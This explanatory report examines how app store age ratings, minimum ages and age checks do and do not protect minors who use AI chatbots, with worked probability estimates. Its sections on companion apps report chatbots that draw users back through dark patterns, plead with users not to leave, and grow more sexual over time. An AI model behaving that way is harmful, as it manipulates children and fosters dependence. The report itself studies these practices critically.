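# App store age ratings, declared audiences and age checks as safeguards for minors using AI chatbots

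## What an age label can do for a child who uses a chatbot

An age rating is the label, such as 13+ or Teen, that an app store shows beside an app to indicate which ages it suits. Apple and Google put these labels on AI chatbots, which are programs that use a language model to reply to whatever a user types or says. The idea comes from films and games. An assessor can watch a whole film before rating it, but no one can read all of a chatbot's replies in advance. The chatbot writes new ones for each user, so two children using the same app may have entirely different conversations.

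A label can help a minor (a person under 18, unless a particular law sets another age) in two ways. A parent may read it and decide against the app, or software on the phone may use it to block the download. Companies also write age rules into their terms of use, state whom their products are for, and check the ages of individual users. People tend to call any of these the app's "age limit", although they work differently and are often inconsistent with one another.

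### How many children use chatbots, and for what

Most UK children who go online now use a chatbot. Ofcom, the UK's communications and online safety regulator, surveyed 2,004 children aged 8 to 17 and their parents in August and September, and published *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* (2026) on 24 November. *When Children Turn to AI Chatbots for More Than Homework* (2026), an account by the online-safety education group Children of the Digital Age, reports that 81% of the surveyed children who use the internet had used a chatbot in the previous six months. The figure was 64% among 2,081 adults in Great Britain.

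According to a Bengali news report on the survey, *Teenagers Now Rely on AI Chatbots for Decisions, Survey Says* (bdnews24.com, 2026, headline translated), 35% of the child users use a chatbot daily and 82% weekly. This means that roughly 28% of all children online use one every day. When asked for their reasons, 54% of the child users named questions and personal interests, 53% schoolwork, and 9% company or someone to talk to. They could give more than one reason. Just over a third of those aged 13 to 17 had role-played with a chatbot, which included asking it to behave like a person.

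The age range behind the 81% matters here, and the accounts differ on it. Telecompaper's *Young people leading use of AI chatbots in UK* gives the figure for ages 11 to 17, where the other two accounts give 8 to 17. If the wider range is correct, and if the sample was spread evenly over the ten ages, then at least 62% of the children aged 8 to 12 had used a chatbot, even supposing that every single teenager had. Thirteen is a common minimum age for online accounts, so a good deal of this use may be by children whom the providers' own terms exclude. (Some of it will be on school tools or on services that admit younger children.)

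An earlier survey gave lower numbers. In May, Ofcom (2026) reported that 56% of children aged 8 to 17 used AI, and that 11% had used it as someone to talk to or "as a friend". The two surveys used different questions, so the difference between 56% and 81% should not be read as a jump in half a year.

The difference between using a chatbot for homework and using one for company roughly matches a difference between products. A general-purpose assistant is a chatbot that a company offers for many tasks and does not sell as a companion; ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude are examples. A companion chatbot is one that a company builds, or a person uses, to simulate a continuing personal relationship. Legal definitions vary by statute. *Character.AI*, a risk assessment by Common Sense Media, a US organisation that reviews media for families, distinguishes companions by their primary purpose of meeting social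 needs and describes them as able to sustain a "relationship" over many conversations.

Children do not use chatbots only for the purposes they are marketed for. *Talking to machines* (Herbert, Lister and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,950 Australian children aged 10 to 17 for the eSafety Commissioner, the country's online safety regulator. It classified chatbots by how companies marketed them, and found that 78% of the children had used an assistant and only 8% a companion. But half of those who had used an assistant had used it for personal or social reasons, such as talking about their feelings or asking for advice on their mental health. The sample came from an online panel, and children may underreport companions that they hide from their parents, so the 8% could well be too low. The finding about assistants matters more for age labels, because a store rates the app, and a child may use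 the same app both for calculations and to confide in.

The main concerns about minors using chatbots are sexual content, advice that encourages self-harm, and emotional dependence. In the Australian survey, 5% of the teenagers who had used a chatbot reported sexual images or sexual chat, and 6% of all the child users reported harmful advice of some kind. Hwb's *Character.AI*, a guide for families on the Welsh government's education site, warns that characters sometimes turn suggestive without prompting and that their constant availability can make a young person dependent on them. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) describes lawsuits by the families of teenagers who had mental health crises or died by suicide after they became attached to chatbots from Character.AI and OpenAI. Age labels are least suited to dependence, because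 a rater can look for a sexual reply, but dependence may develop over months of replies that are each unobjectionable. Ofcom's *Artificial Intimacy* (2026), a discussion paper on AI companions, also addresses this problem.

### Four kinds of age

An **age rating** belongs to the store. The developer answers a questionnaire about the app, and the store computes the label from the answers.

A **minimum age** is a term of the contract between the company and the user. Someone younger who opens an account breaks the contract, but the company can act on this only if it finds out.

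A **declared audience** is the range of ages that a company says its product is for, usually in its terms of use or store listing. It doesn't bar people outside that range, so a company can design a product for adults and still let 13-year-olds hold accounts.

An **age check** is a procedure a service uses to establish an individual user's age, or at least an age band, from more than the user's own claim. Methods range from checking identity documents to estimating age from behaviour. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* explains that ChatGPT's check places each account in one of two groups, under 18 or 18 and over, and that an adult placed in the wrong group can verify their age to be moved. Asking users to type in a birth date is not an age check in this sense, because nobody tests the answer.

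A company can publish a rating, a minimum age and a declared audience without knowing anything about the user. Of the four measures, only an age check provides information about that person. It is also the only one that burdens adults, because they have to go through it too.

Character.AI, a service on which people talk to AI characters created by other users, shows how far an app's Google and Apple ratings, minimum age and declared audience can diverge. Google Play's listing, *Character AI*, carried the rating Teen, for ages 13 and up, when the company last updated the app there in May 2026. Apple's App Store rates the same app 18+ in at least one of its national storefronts. ConductAtlas' *Character.ai Terms of Service* (2026), an archived record of the terms of 5 May, gives the minimum age as 13, or 16 in the UK and the European Economic Area. On the declared audience, ConductAtlas' *Character.ai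 Privacy Policy* (2026) records the company's statement that the services are "not designed for minors under 13". That statement sets a lower age limit but doesn't specify whether the services were designed for teenagers or adults.

Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chat for users under 18 by 25 November 2025 and introduce an age check with the same threshold (Nolan, 2025, *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits*). According to Hwb, minors will still be able to use Stories, guided narratives in which the user's decisions affect the plot.

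| Kind of age | Who sets it | Age for Character.AI |
|---|---|---|
| Age rating, Google Play | The store, from the developer's answers | Teen (13 and over) |
| Age rating, Apple's App Store | The store, from the developer's answers | 18+ |
| Minimum age | Character.AI | 13; 16 in the UK and European Economic Area |
| Declared audience | Character.AI | 13 and over |
| Age check | Character.AI | 18, for open-ended chat only |

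A family may encounter an age of 13, 16 or 18, depending on its phone, its country and the feature the child opens. In the United States, the terms allow a 15-year-old to use the app and the declared audience includes them, but the age check should keep them out of the main feature. In London, the same user should not have an account at all. A parent who looked only at Google's label would not learn about these differences.

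Some of the disagreement is harmless, because a company can consistently admit people at 13 and reserve one feature for adults. The gap between Teen and 18+ is harder to explain, because both labels are supposed to indicate which ages the same app suits. Outside reviewers support the 18+ label. Common Sense Media advises that nobody under 18 should use Character.AI, and Hwb calls its content unsuitable for under-18s.

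A company may also set an age limit before it has the checks to enforce it. In the month when the ban took effect, PiunikaWeb's *Character AI age verification rollout currently restricted to US* (2025) found that the company offered verification only to US users and was still introducing it gradually there. According to Hwb's undated guide for Welsh parents, which describes the ban as still in preparation, users enter their own date of birth and can easily enter a false one. While that was so, children in Wales could bypass the age limit this way.

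### The chain behind a rating

Suppose a 14-year-old tries to get a chatbot app that should be rated 18+. The rating keeps the child from using the chatbot only if four conditions hold.

1. The label is right. If the store shows 13+, every later safeguard works from the wrong number.
2. The device or account holds the child's true age. To the software, a 14-year-old on an account with an adult's birth date is an adult.
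3. A control acts on the label. A rating that nothing enforces is advice, and a child may ignore advice.
4. The child has no other route to the chatbot, such as its website, a friend's phone or a parent's tablet.

Hwb's instructions leave much of this to parents. On Android, a parent opens the Play store's settings, switches on parental controls, sets a PIN and selects the rating that best matches the child. This relies on the parent's knowledge of the child rather than a recorded birth date. On an iPhone, the parent first needs Family Sharing, Apple's system for linked family accounts, and then goes through several menus under Screen Time to reach the age limit for apps. Whether these controls block Character.AI would depend on the brand of phone. The Teen setting on Android would allow the app, but any limit below 18+ on an iPhone would block it wherever Apple's listing shows 18+.

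Some arithmetic makes the weakness of such a chain plain. Let the label be right with probability 0.9, let the account hold the true age with probability 0.7, and let a control act on the label with probability 0.5. These numbers are invented for illustration. If the three conditions are independent of one another, the chance that all of them hold is

0.9 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.315,

so the label stops about 32% of attempts, although none of the three conditions fails more than half the time. An open website lowers the figure further. If half of the children whom the store turns away simply use the website instead, the label keeps about 16% from the chatbot.

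If labels were perfect and the other two probabilities stayed the same, the 32% would rise only to 35%. Raising the use of controls from 0.5 to 0.9 instead would bring it to about 57%. Under these assumptions, a campaign for more accurate ratings would achieve little on its own, because in most homes the birth date would still be false or the controls would still be off.

The 32% estimate assumes that the three conditions are independent, which is quite possibly false. A parent who enters a child's real birth date is probably also more likely to switch on the controls. If every account with a working control also held the true age, the label would stop 45% of attempts (0.9 × 0.5), but the extra protection would go to children whose parents already supervise them, and the least supervised children would benefit least from the label. The failures could also fall on different families, which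 would lower the figure below 32%. Without any assumption about how the three conditions are related, the same probabilities allow anything from 10% to 50%.

Closing the website would still leave teenagers able to use another chatbot. A teenager who cannot install a companion app can ask a general-purpose assistant to play a character, and the Australian survey found that half of the children who used assistants already turned to them for personal or social reasons. If the assistant has a lower age rating, the control on the phone will allow it. That teenager would still be counted as stopped in the example's 32%.

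## How app stores assign and revise age ratings

App stores rely on self-certification, in which the developer's own answers determine the age rating, and the number of apps leaves them little alternative. *QwenSafe* (Denipitiyage, Seneviratne and Seneviratne, 2026) reports an average of 1,863 new apps a day on Apple's store and 1,617 on Google Play. Video-game raters have also moved to self-certification. They used to issue about 1,500 licences a year and now issue that many a day, according to Better Internet for Kids (2026), an EU initiative on children's online safety.

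Apple and Google use different forms and different rules for turning the answers into age ratings, which helps explain how Character.AI can be rated Teen in one store and 18+ in the other.

### Apple's questionnaire

Developers fill in Apple's form on App Store Connect, the website where they manage their apps. Apple's *Set an app age rating* describes the procedure.

1. The developer ticks the controls that the app contains, such as parental controls or age checks, and its capabilities, such as open web browsing or messaging between users.
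2. For each type of sensitive content, the developer states whether it appears infrequently, frequently or not at all. A few items, gambling among them, take a plain yes or no.
3. Apple computes a global rating from the answers, along with separate ratings for countries that have their own rules.
4. The developer can replace the result with a higher rating but not a lower one. If the app's licence agreement sets a minimum age above the computed rating, the developer has to raise the rating to match.
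5. The app goes to App Review, the Apple team that approves apps before publication.

Apple's *Age ratings values and definitions* attaches an age to every possible answer, and in effect the app gets the highest age that any single answer calls for. If the answers call for ages a₁, a₂, …, aₙ, the rating is

max(a₁, a₂, …, aₙ).

Mild items therefore never add up. An app with six kinds of content at 9+ stays at 9+, while one answer at 18+ settles the rating for the whole app. These are the answers most likely to matter for a chatbot:

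| Type of content | Infrequent | Frequent |
|---|---|---|
| Profanity or crude humour | 9+ | 13+ |
| Mature or suggestive themes | 9+ | 16+ |
| Medical or treatment information | 13+ | 16+ |
| Alcohol, tobacco or drug references | 13+ | 18+ |
| Realistic violence | 13+ | 18+ |
| Sexual content or nudity | 13+ | 18+ |
| Graphic sexual content | Barred from the store | Barred from the store |

Some of these categories cover more than their names suggest. Mature themes include war, real-world crime and moral dilemmas, which any general-purpose assistant will discuss. Sexual content starts at mild romantic intimacy and includes erotic dialogue. If explicit text counts as graphic content, the last row of the table gives a developer whose chatbot occasionally produces it a strong reason to answer "none", because an honest answer would keep the app out of the store.

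It is harder to decide what "frequent" means for a chatbot. Apple's definitions don't give a number, and the answer depends on which users the developer considers. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that 2% of users engage a chatbot in sexual role-play, that half of the replies they get are sexual, and that no other users get sexual replies. If everyone sends the same number of messages, 1% of all replies are sexual. A developer could reasonably call that infrequent, which gives a rating of 13+. But for a 14-year-old among the 2%, half of the replies are sexual, and an app rated on that basis would be 18+.

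App Review could in principle catch a wrong answer, but a reviewer can read only a small sample of what a chatbot might write. Denipitiyage and colleagues describe Apple's review as manual and Google's as largely automated, so they used Apple's ratings as the standard for checking Android apps. Apple has also tightened its rule against apps that hide a feature during review and reveal it after approval, and apps that break the rule can be removed from the store. That rule covers deliberate concealment, but a developer may not know what its chatbot will write for a determined teenager.

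### The 2025 change of tiers

Until July 2025, Apple's age ratings were 4+, 9+, 12+ and 17+. Apple then replaced 12+ and 17+ with 13+, 16+ and 18+, as MacRumors' *Apple Overhauls App Store Age Ratings* reported. It gave every existing app a new rating based on the answers already on file, then required developers to answer additional questions about in-app controls, capabilities, medical or wellness content and violence. Developers who had not answered by 31 January 2026 could no longer submit updates.

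The old 17+ rating covered both a web browser and a gambling app. Under the new scheme, open web access and frequent suggestive themes lead to 16+, while gambling and frequent sexual content lead to 18+. A parent can now allow apps rated 16+ and block those rated 18+. Devices on older operating systems still show the old ratings, so two phones in one household may display different ages for the same app.

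In the same announcement, Apple required developers to count everything their apps produce, "including AI assistants and chatbot functionality", when reporting how often sensitive content appears, according to PPC Land's *Apple updates App Store age ratings system with granular controls*. A developer who adds a chatbot to a shopping app therefore has to consider the chatbot's replies as well as the product pages. Apple did not explain how to estimate the frequency of sensitive content in replies that have not yet been generated.

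### The November 2026 declaration

In November 2026 Apple announced a question about virtual companions. Levytam (2026) reported it on 3 November in *Apple to Require 18+ Ratings for Dating Apps and Romantic Virtual Companions*, and Apple's notice is on its developer news page, *Siri AI is now open to all developers*. The new content descriptor, the note beside a rating that names the sensitive material or feature behind it, is Dating and Relationships. Apple defines it as "features that enable dating or relationship connections between real people" and/or with "a virtual companion that engages a user in sexual or romantic content". In its table of definitions, Apple gives the example of a persistent character, avatar or conversational companion, and counts exchanges "whether scripted or generated".

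An app with this descriptor is rated at least 18+. The equivalent rating is A18 in Brazil and 19+ in South Korea. In Brazil, a developer who thinks its app deserves a lower rating can ask the Ministry of Justice for an official one.

Apple added the question to the questionnaire on 16 November 2026. Developers must answer it whenever they submit an update or edit the questionnaire, and all apps must have an answer on file by 12 January 2027. Apple's notice lists no penalty for missing that date, though developers who don't answer will at least be unable to update their apps. *Apple's age rating deadline*, a post on Apple's developer forum, reproduces a final reminder from the previous round, in which the only stated consequence was losing the ability to submit updates. If Apple does the same this time, a companion app that its developer no longer maintains could remain on sale under its old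 rating.

The new question has no frequency scale, which removes the difficulty about frequency for romantic companions. Before November, a developer could report infrequent sexual content and receive a 13+ rating. Now a truthful yes results in an 18+ rating, even if the companion rarely flirts.

The descriptor does not apply to a companion that acts only as a friend, because it is not romantic or sexual, although a child can become dependent on such a companion too. A general-purpose assistant may play a boyfriend if a user asks, and Apple initially leaves the developer to decide whether that makes it a companion that "engages" the user.

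### Google Play and the IARC questionnaire

Google's store uses the International Age Rating Coalition (IARC), through which several countries' rating boards share one questionnaire, instead of setting its own rating rules. The developer opens the form in Google's Play Console, picks a category for the app and answers questions about its content. This takes about five minutes, according to *The Play Console questionnaire that quietly decides your app's distribution*, a post by TheIOn-Project, which sells developer tools.

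Each board then applies its own rules to the same answers, as Google's *Content rating requirements for apps, games and the ads served on both* explains. The Entertainment Software Rating Board (ESRB) supplies the label for the Americas, Pan European Game Information (PEGI) supplies it for most of Europe and parts of the Middle East, and other boards supply it for Germany and Brazil. Australia's board rates only games, so a chatbot there gets a generic IARC rating of 3+, 7+, 12+, 16+ or 18+. The developer also receives a certificate and can use its number in other participating stores instead of answering the questions again. Apple's iPhone store does not take part, so a developer has to fill in a separate form to list a chatbot there.

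PEGI's "Parental guidance recommended" label seems well suited to chatbots. It is for apps that have no fixed content to classify, and PEGI's standard example is a streaming service with a wide and changing catalogue. The label warns parents that unsuitable material may appear, but it gives no age.

IARC also attaches notices about interactive features: purchases, contact with other users, location sharing and internet access. In the Americas, according to ESRB, these notices "do not influence the rating assignment of a product". Apple does count some of these features in its ratings, and open web access alone raises an app to 16+.

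Europe has begun to move towards Apple's approach for games. Since 1 June 2026, PEGI (2026) has let interactive features raise the age rating of newly submitted games. Its new criteria cover spending, paid random items, unrestricted communication and "play-by-appointment", meaning rewards for coming back, such as daily quests and login streaks. For games that go through IARC, the new questions are being phased in with version 11 of the questionnaire, and PEGI's staff can correct ratings manually in the meantime. TechSpot reported that ESRB has no plans to follow.

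Play-by-appointment is the criterion closest to the worry about emotional dependence, because it concerns how a product draws people back. Some companion apps do something similar. In the App Store listing for its companion app Replika, Luka promises that the app will check in with users and "not just when you open the app". However, PEGI wrote the criterion for games, and Replika is listed as a health and fitness app.

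### Whether the forms ask about generative AI

Apple's form has no question specifically about generative AI. Its published table of every descriptor, control and capability mentions generated output only in the definition of romantic companions. Even "Messaging and Chat" means users talking to one another.

The evidence on the IARC questionnaire is less direct. AI does not appear in IARC's list of interactive features, PEGI's new criteria or TheIOn-Project's list of topics, which includes violence, language, gambling and location sharing. None of these sources reproduces the whole questionnaire, so it could include a question about AI, but there is no sign of one.

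Google has a separate policy, *AI-Generated Content*, that explicitly covers conversational chatbots. It requires developers to prevent certain prohibited content, such as material that facilitates child abuse, and to include a button in the app for reporting offensive replies to the developer. The policy sets no age limit and does not affect the app's age rating.

Leaving AI out of the forms is easier to defend for content that a developer can inspect in advance than for a chatbot's replies. The argument for leaving it out is that a sexual scene is the same whether a person or a model wrote it, and that a question about the technology would put a spelling checker in the same group as a virtual girlfriend. Neither form records whether the developer can inspect an app's content in advance.

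### ChatGPT and Replika in both stores

In June 2026, the App Store rated *ChatGPT*, a general-purpose assistant, 13+, which is the rating that OpenAI's declared answers call for. OpenAI reported infrequent realistic violence, sexual content, medical information, and references to alcohol or drugs, each of which alone calls for 13+. The other content it declared, such as profanity and wellness topics, calls for 9+ or lower.

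Under Apple's regional tables, the same answers result in a rating of A14 in Brazil because of the drug references, 12+ in South Korea, and 16+ in Vietnam because of the realistic violence. An iPhone running an operating system older than version 26 would show 12+.

The rating also depends on what OpenAI did not declare. The App Store's *ChatGPT* listing included mature or suggestive themes in April 2025, when the app was rated 12+, but not in June 2026. Under Apple's definition, an assistant that regularly answers questions about wars and crimes could hardly avoid such themes. Declaring them as "infrequent" would have left the rating at 13+, while "frequent" would have raised it to 16+.

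Google Play's *ChatGPT* listing showed a rating of Teen in January 2026. The *ChatGPT* page from MixRank, a company that tracks apps, adds the descriptor "Diverse Content: Discretion Advised". The two stores therefore agree on the age, but Apple's listing names ten kinds of content or feature, while Google's label, as MixRank recorded it, gives one general warning.

Replika's ratings do not follow from its answers in the same way. The App Store's *Replika* listing shows 18+, yet Luka declared only infrequent profanity and wellness topics, both of which call for 9+. Luka almost certainly used the developer's option to set a higher age. The same gap existed before Apple changed its tiers. In May 2024, the App Store's *Replika* listing showed 17+ with mild profanity as the only descriptor, so a parent could have learned that the app was for adults but would have seen no other reason for the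 rating.

The companion app Replika has a Teen rating on Google Play, according to Protect Young Eyes' *Replika App Review*, a guide for parents that rates the app's risk of sexual content as high.

| | ChatGPT | Replika |
|---|---|---|
| Highest age that its answers to Apple call for | 13+ | 9+ |
| Age that Apple shows | 13+ | 18+ |
| Age on Google Play in the Americas | Teen (13 and over) | Teen (13 and over) |
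| Apple's minimum if the developer declares a romantic companion | 18+ | 18+ |

Apple's rule on licence agreements probably explains part of the gap in Replika's ratings. A company whose terms admit only adults must apply the same minimum age to its Apple rating. Google's *Content Ratings*, by contrast, tells developers that a rating covers the app's content and excludes matters such as consumer agreements. Google also warns users that a rating does not show whether an app is meant for people of a particular age. Its instructions describe no way to raise a rating directly, but a developer who thinks the rating is too low can fill in the questionnaire again.

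Character.AI's gap must have another cause, because its terms admit 13-year-olds in most countries. Either the company gave Apple answers that led to an 18+ rating, or it chose the higher rating itself.

Such gaps also occur with other kinds of apps. Denipitiyage and colleagues, using Australian data from before Apple changed its rating tiers, found that The Sims FreePlay was rated R18+ on Android and 15+ on iPhones, although the game and screenshots were the same. Google's label listed simulated gambling and purchases, while Apple's listed sexual content and alcohol, among other things. Netflix was rated 12+ in both stores, but for reasons that barely overlapped. They also cite a Canadian Centre for Child Protection investigation that found Google Play often showed a Teen rating where Apple showed 17+.

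Replika is already rated 18+ on Apple's store, so answering yes to Apple's new question should leave its rating unchanged and add a descriptor that explains the rating to parents. Ratings should rise for romantic companion apps whose developers have never used the option to set a higher age rating. Such an app, if it reports infrequent sexual content and nothing stronger, would go from 13+ to 18+ on Apple's store, but its Google Play label would not change.

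### What can change a rating

A new questionnaire affects the most apps. Apple re-rated its whole catalogue at once in 2025, and the companion question applies to every app by January 2027. PEGI announced that from 1 October 2026 it would reclassify certain groups of existing games without waiting for their developers.

Rating boards and regulators can also change an individual app's age rating. IARC's boards monitor the ratings that the questionnaire produces and send corrections directly to the stores. When Google adopted the system, IARC planned manual checks on the most popular apps, according to BetaNews' *Google revamps age rating system for Android apps in Play Store*. Those checks would mostly cover large chatbots and leave small companion apps largely unexamined. If a board refuses to classify an app, Google removes it from that board's territory. On Apple's store, authorities in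 Australia, Brazil and South Korea can have a rating changed for their own countries. Apple describes no outside board with that power elsewhere.

A new law can change the age rating of a whole class of apps. Help Net Security's *Apple blocks 18+ app downloads in select markets* reports that in Brazil, any app whose developer declares loot boxes (purchases with random contents) now moves to 18+.

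Complaints are a weaker way to change a rating. The appeal that Google describes is for developers, who get a link to the rating board in the certificate email and will usually want a lower age. PEGI has a complaints board. A parent who finds a sexual reply in a Teen app can report it through the button that Google requires, but the report goes to the company that answered the rating questionnaire. Newspapers have no formal role in either system. A story can embarrass a developer into correcting its questionnaire answers or prompt a board to review the app, and the rating then changes through one of the other routes.

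Google requires developers to complete a new questionnaire whenever a change to content or features would alter their answers, and it can suspend or remove an app for misrepresentation. Apple lets developers edit their answers and checks each new version. These rules suit software that changes when the developer submits a new version to the store, but the model behind a chatbot usually runs on the company's servers. The company can replace it overnight with one that produces more flirtatious replies, without submitting a new version for Apple's App Review to examine.

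## Whether ratings match what chatbots say

Developers can replace a chatbot's model without sending the store a new version. This is part of a larger argument that no fixed age rating can describe a chatbot. If that argument is right, better questionnaires and stricter review would be largely wasted effort.

### The argument against a fixed rating

The argument has three premises.

1. An age rating summarises content that somebody can know when the store assigns the rating.
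2. What a chatbot writes depends on the user, the conversation so far and the version of the model, and none of these is settled at that time.
3. The developer therefore cannot know the answers that it certifies in the questionnaire.

If all three are true, a parent learns very little from a rating computed from those answers, however honest the developer is. The third premise is also a problem for the developer, because Google requires "complete and accurate responses to every question".

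The second premise is true, and at least one developer says so. VikiViki's *Content Rating* (2026), a page for users of the role-play app, explains that AI generates most of the app's content in real time and that conversations may cover a wide range of themes. Developers also change their products. *Playing Games with My Heart*, a study of companion apps by Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026), mentions the distress among Replika's users when the company removed erotic role-play from the app. That change made any earlier judgement about Replika's sexual content out of date.

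The first premise is too strict. Apple rates any app with open web access at least 16+, although nobody knows which pages its users will visit. The rating is based on what the app makes possible, and a store could rate chatbots the same way.

### Rating what a chatbot can do

A form based on capabilities would include questions about whether a chatbot keeps up a persona, remembers earlier conversations, sends messages first, generates images or takes part in sexual role-play. Apple's new question about romantic companions is a step in this direction because it concerns a feature.

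Almost any language model can play a romantic partner unless it is restricted. If ratings covered everything the underlying model could do, a homework assistant would get the same rating as a virtual girlfriend. Rating chatbots with their filters in place would separate the two, but someone would have to check whether the filters work.

Some capabilities need no such test because developers build them into the app deliberately. Rauh and colleagues show how much of a companion app is designed this way. From a list of more than 130 apps, they picked the five with the most users among those that simulate relationships and let users customise their characters: Replika, Linky, Paradot, HiWaifu and Nomi. In November 2025, one researcher followed a script through each app in three rounds, creating an account and a character, using the free features, and then paying for a subscription. The researcher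 also left each app unused for 4 hours and for 25 hours to see what it would send. Two people independently annotated the recordings of the second and third rounds.

The annotators recorded 171 instances of human-like design, such as a character that claims to feel hungry or proposes a walk. Of these, 67 were in the interface and 84 were in text or images that the models generated. The annotators could not assign the other 20 to either group. At least 39% of the human-like design was therefore in the interface, which stays the same for every user until the company changes it, so a reviewer could find it in an afternoon.

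The same is true of some of the sexual material. Linky and HiWaifu displayed sexualised content on the first screen, whether or not the user had looked for it. Linky also sent dozens of notifications a day, most of them suggestive. The annotators counted 32 instances of objectification or erotica across the five apps, 24 of them in Linky and none in Replika. A developer can answer a question about its app's opening screen without predicting any conversations, and the difference between Linky and Replika suggests that ratings could help parents compare companion apps.

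These counts come from short sessions on new accounts, registered as male and asking for female characters. They do not estimate how often the models write sexual replies, and they could not detect behaviour that develops over weeks. Content ratings are also narrow, because questions about sex, violence or drugs would not detect the ways these apps try to keep people using them. The annotators found 276 dark patterns, which are interface designs that benefit the company at the user's expense. Every app used some means of drawing people back, such as a daily reward or a message expressing worry after an absence. When the researcher told Nomi's character that the account was about to be closed, it replied "Wait, please don't go!"

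### Rating what a chatbot does in tests

Another reply is to test the chatbot and base its rating on the worst output from the tests, so that the developer certifies a test result instead of a guess.

How much a clean result means depends on the number of tests. Suppose that a share *p* of conversations contains a reply unsuitable for a 14-year-old, and that a tester holds *n* independent conversations. The chance of seeing at least one such reply is

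1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

| Share of conversations with an unsuitable reply | 300 tests | 1,000 tests | 30,000 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 95% | Over 99.9% | Almost 100% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3% | 10% | 95% |

A thousand test conversations will almost certainly reveal the problem in the worse chatbot but probably miss it in the better one. If ten million people each had one conversation a month with the better one, about 1,000 of them would still get an unsuitable reply every month. Parents can't be certain, from any affordable number of tests, that a chatbot will never give such a reply.

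The table also shows a flaw in rating chatbots by their worst output. The more a company tests, the higher its rating is likely to be, so a careful company could get 18+ and a careless one 13+ for chatbots that behave identically. Testers who try to break the filters make this worse, because they will eventually get something unsuitable out of almost any chatbot. A workable scheme would fix the number of test conversations and the kind of user the tester imitates, such as a curious 14-year-old, and would base the rating on how often the chatbot produces unsuitable output.

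A test of the ratings would also have to standardize the length of the conversations. Some companion chatbots become more sexual the longer a person uses them, as one of Grok's characters did in 2025, so a tester who stops after ten minutes would miss this change.

A standard set of tests would also make it practical to re-rate a chatbot whenever its model changes, since a company could rerun the same conversations automatically. But the company decides whether a change is large enough to report, and on services where users create the characters, the content changes every day even when the model stays the same.

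A store that doesn't trust tests can give chatbots a high age rating by default. Google already treats apps without a rating like high-maturity apps. VikiViki also has high ratings, 17+ on Apple's store and Mature 17+ on Google Play, according to its own page, although Apple had retired its 17+ tier by the date on that page. Google's questionnaire can evidently produce an adult rating for a role-play chatbot, even though Character.AI and Replika are rated only Teen on Google Play. But if every chatbot were rated 17+ or 18+, the label would no longer help parents choose between them, and parents who wanted their child to have a homework assistant would have a reason to switch the control off.

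So the third premise holds only in a weak form. A developer cannot know every reply, but it can know what it instructed the model to do, what its app displays and how often the chatbot fails its tests. An honest rating is an estimate of how a chatbot usually behaves with a certain kind of user, and it goes out of date.

### What online games did about unpredictable content

Online games raised the same problem earlier. A rater can play through a game but can't hear what strangers will later say over voice chat. Rating boards mostly dealt with this by rating the game itself and adding a notice that users can interact. They left what players said to each other to the game company's moderators.

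That division doesn't suit chatbots. A rater can still inspect the rest of a game after setting aside its unpredictable part, but a chatbot's main content is its replies, so a rating of ChatGPT that left them out would cover little more than the menus and settings page.

In another respect, a chatbot is easier to rate than a chat room. A chatbot company writes the model's instructions, can run as many test conversations as it likes before release, and can filter each reply before the user sees it, whereas a games company cannot test in advance what its players will write. The chatbot company also cannot excuse an offending message by saying that a stranger wrote it, except in part on services such as Talkie and Character.AI, where users write the characters and the company's model generates their replies.

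Ratings can also be wrong for games with fixed content, whose developers can know exactly what the games contain. SuperParent's *Google Play Store Wrestles With Violent, Disturbing Games Rated as Kid-Friendly* reports that in 2019 *Wired* sent Google a list of 36 games on its store with inappropriate age ratings. One zombie game, full of guns and realistic by its own description, was rated PEGI 3. A later study by Xiao, which Denipitiyage and colleagues cite, found British apps with paid random items that were rated 4+ or 9+ even though the apps themselves barred users under 18.

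### How often the answers are wrong

Denipitiyage and colleagues come closest to measuring how often developers' answers are wrong. Their model, QwenSafe, uses an app's store description and screenshots to identify which of twelve Apple content descriptors apply. They trained it on 2,340 popular iPhone apps from 2023 and tested it on 981 others. In 9.37% of the test apps, or about 92, QwenSafe detected at least one descriptor that the developer had not declared.

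Not all of these omissions would change a rating. An app that is already 17+ for gambling stays at 17+ if its developer doesn't declare swearing. The clearest cases of a wrong rating are the 21 apps rated 4+, because that rating allows no objectionable material. The test set held at most 260 apps with that rating, so QwenSafe found at least 8% of them to be rated too low.

Both figures depend on QwenSafe's accuracy. On average, it found only 51% of the descriptors that developers had declared, and 51% of those for sexual content, so it probably missed undeclared ones too. It also raises false alarms. When it judged content to be strong, the developer's answer agreed only about 27% of the time. Some of those disagreements may be developers' mistakes, but if most are QwenSafe's, the true number of apps rated too low could be well below 92. The researchers kept only training examples that matched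 developers' answers, so if developers habitually leave something out, the tool will have learned to leave it out as well.

For chatbots, the figure is more likely to be too low, because QwenSafe works from the material a developer chooses for the store page, which does not have to include any of the chatbot's typical replies.

Denipitiyage and colleagues also explain why different ratings for the same app in two stores don't prove that the developer gave a false answer. Under Apple's old rules, an app with infrequent nudity had to be rated at least 12+. In Australia, an Android game with very mild nudity could be rated G, for general audiences. A developer could therefore describe the same scene accurately on both forms and get different age ratings.

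In October 2026 Singapore's media regulator, the Infocomm Media Development Authority, issued its first assessment of app stores. It found gaps in how the stores review apps and in the accuracy of age ratings.

Child-safety groups compare ratings with what they see when they use an app. *Failing The Kids It Claims To Protect*, by the US campaign group National Center on Sexual Exploitation, reports sex games rated for 4-year-olds and apps for meeting strangers rated for 12-year-olds. Protect Young Eyes found explicit personalities among the user-made characters on Character.AI and called its store ratings, then 17+ and Teen, inconsistent and misleading. These findings show that apps with plainly wrong ratings get through review, but they can't show how common wrong ratings are because the groups look for bad examples.

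In Australia, eSafety questioned four AI companion services and found serious gaps in their basic safeguards for children. The services had relied on app store ratings, which the stores calculate from developers' answers. The services and the stores were therefore depending on each other to keep children out, and neither had established users' ages.

### Grok's companion characters

In 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, added animated companions to Grok, its general-purpose assistant. One, Ani, is flirtatious and gains new "abilities" as a person keeps talking to her. Daily Citizen's *A.I. Company Releases Sexually-Explicit Chatbot* gives the app's Apple rating as 12+. The outlet belongs to Focus on the Family, a Christian campaign group, but 9to5Mac recorded content descriptors consistent with that rating, including mature or suggestive themes, medical information and profanity, each marked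 "infrequent/mild".

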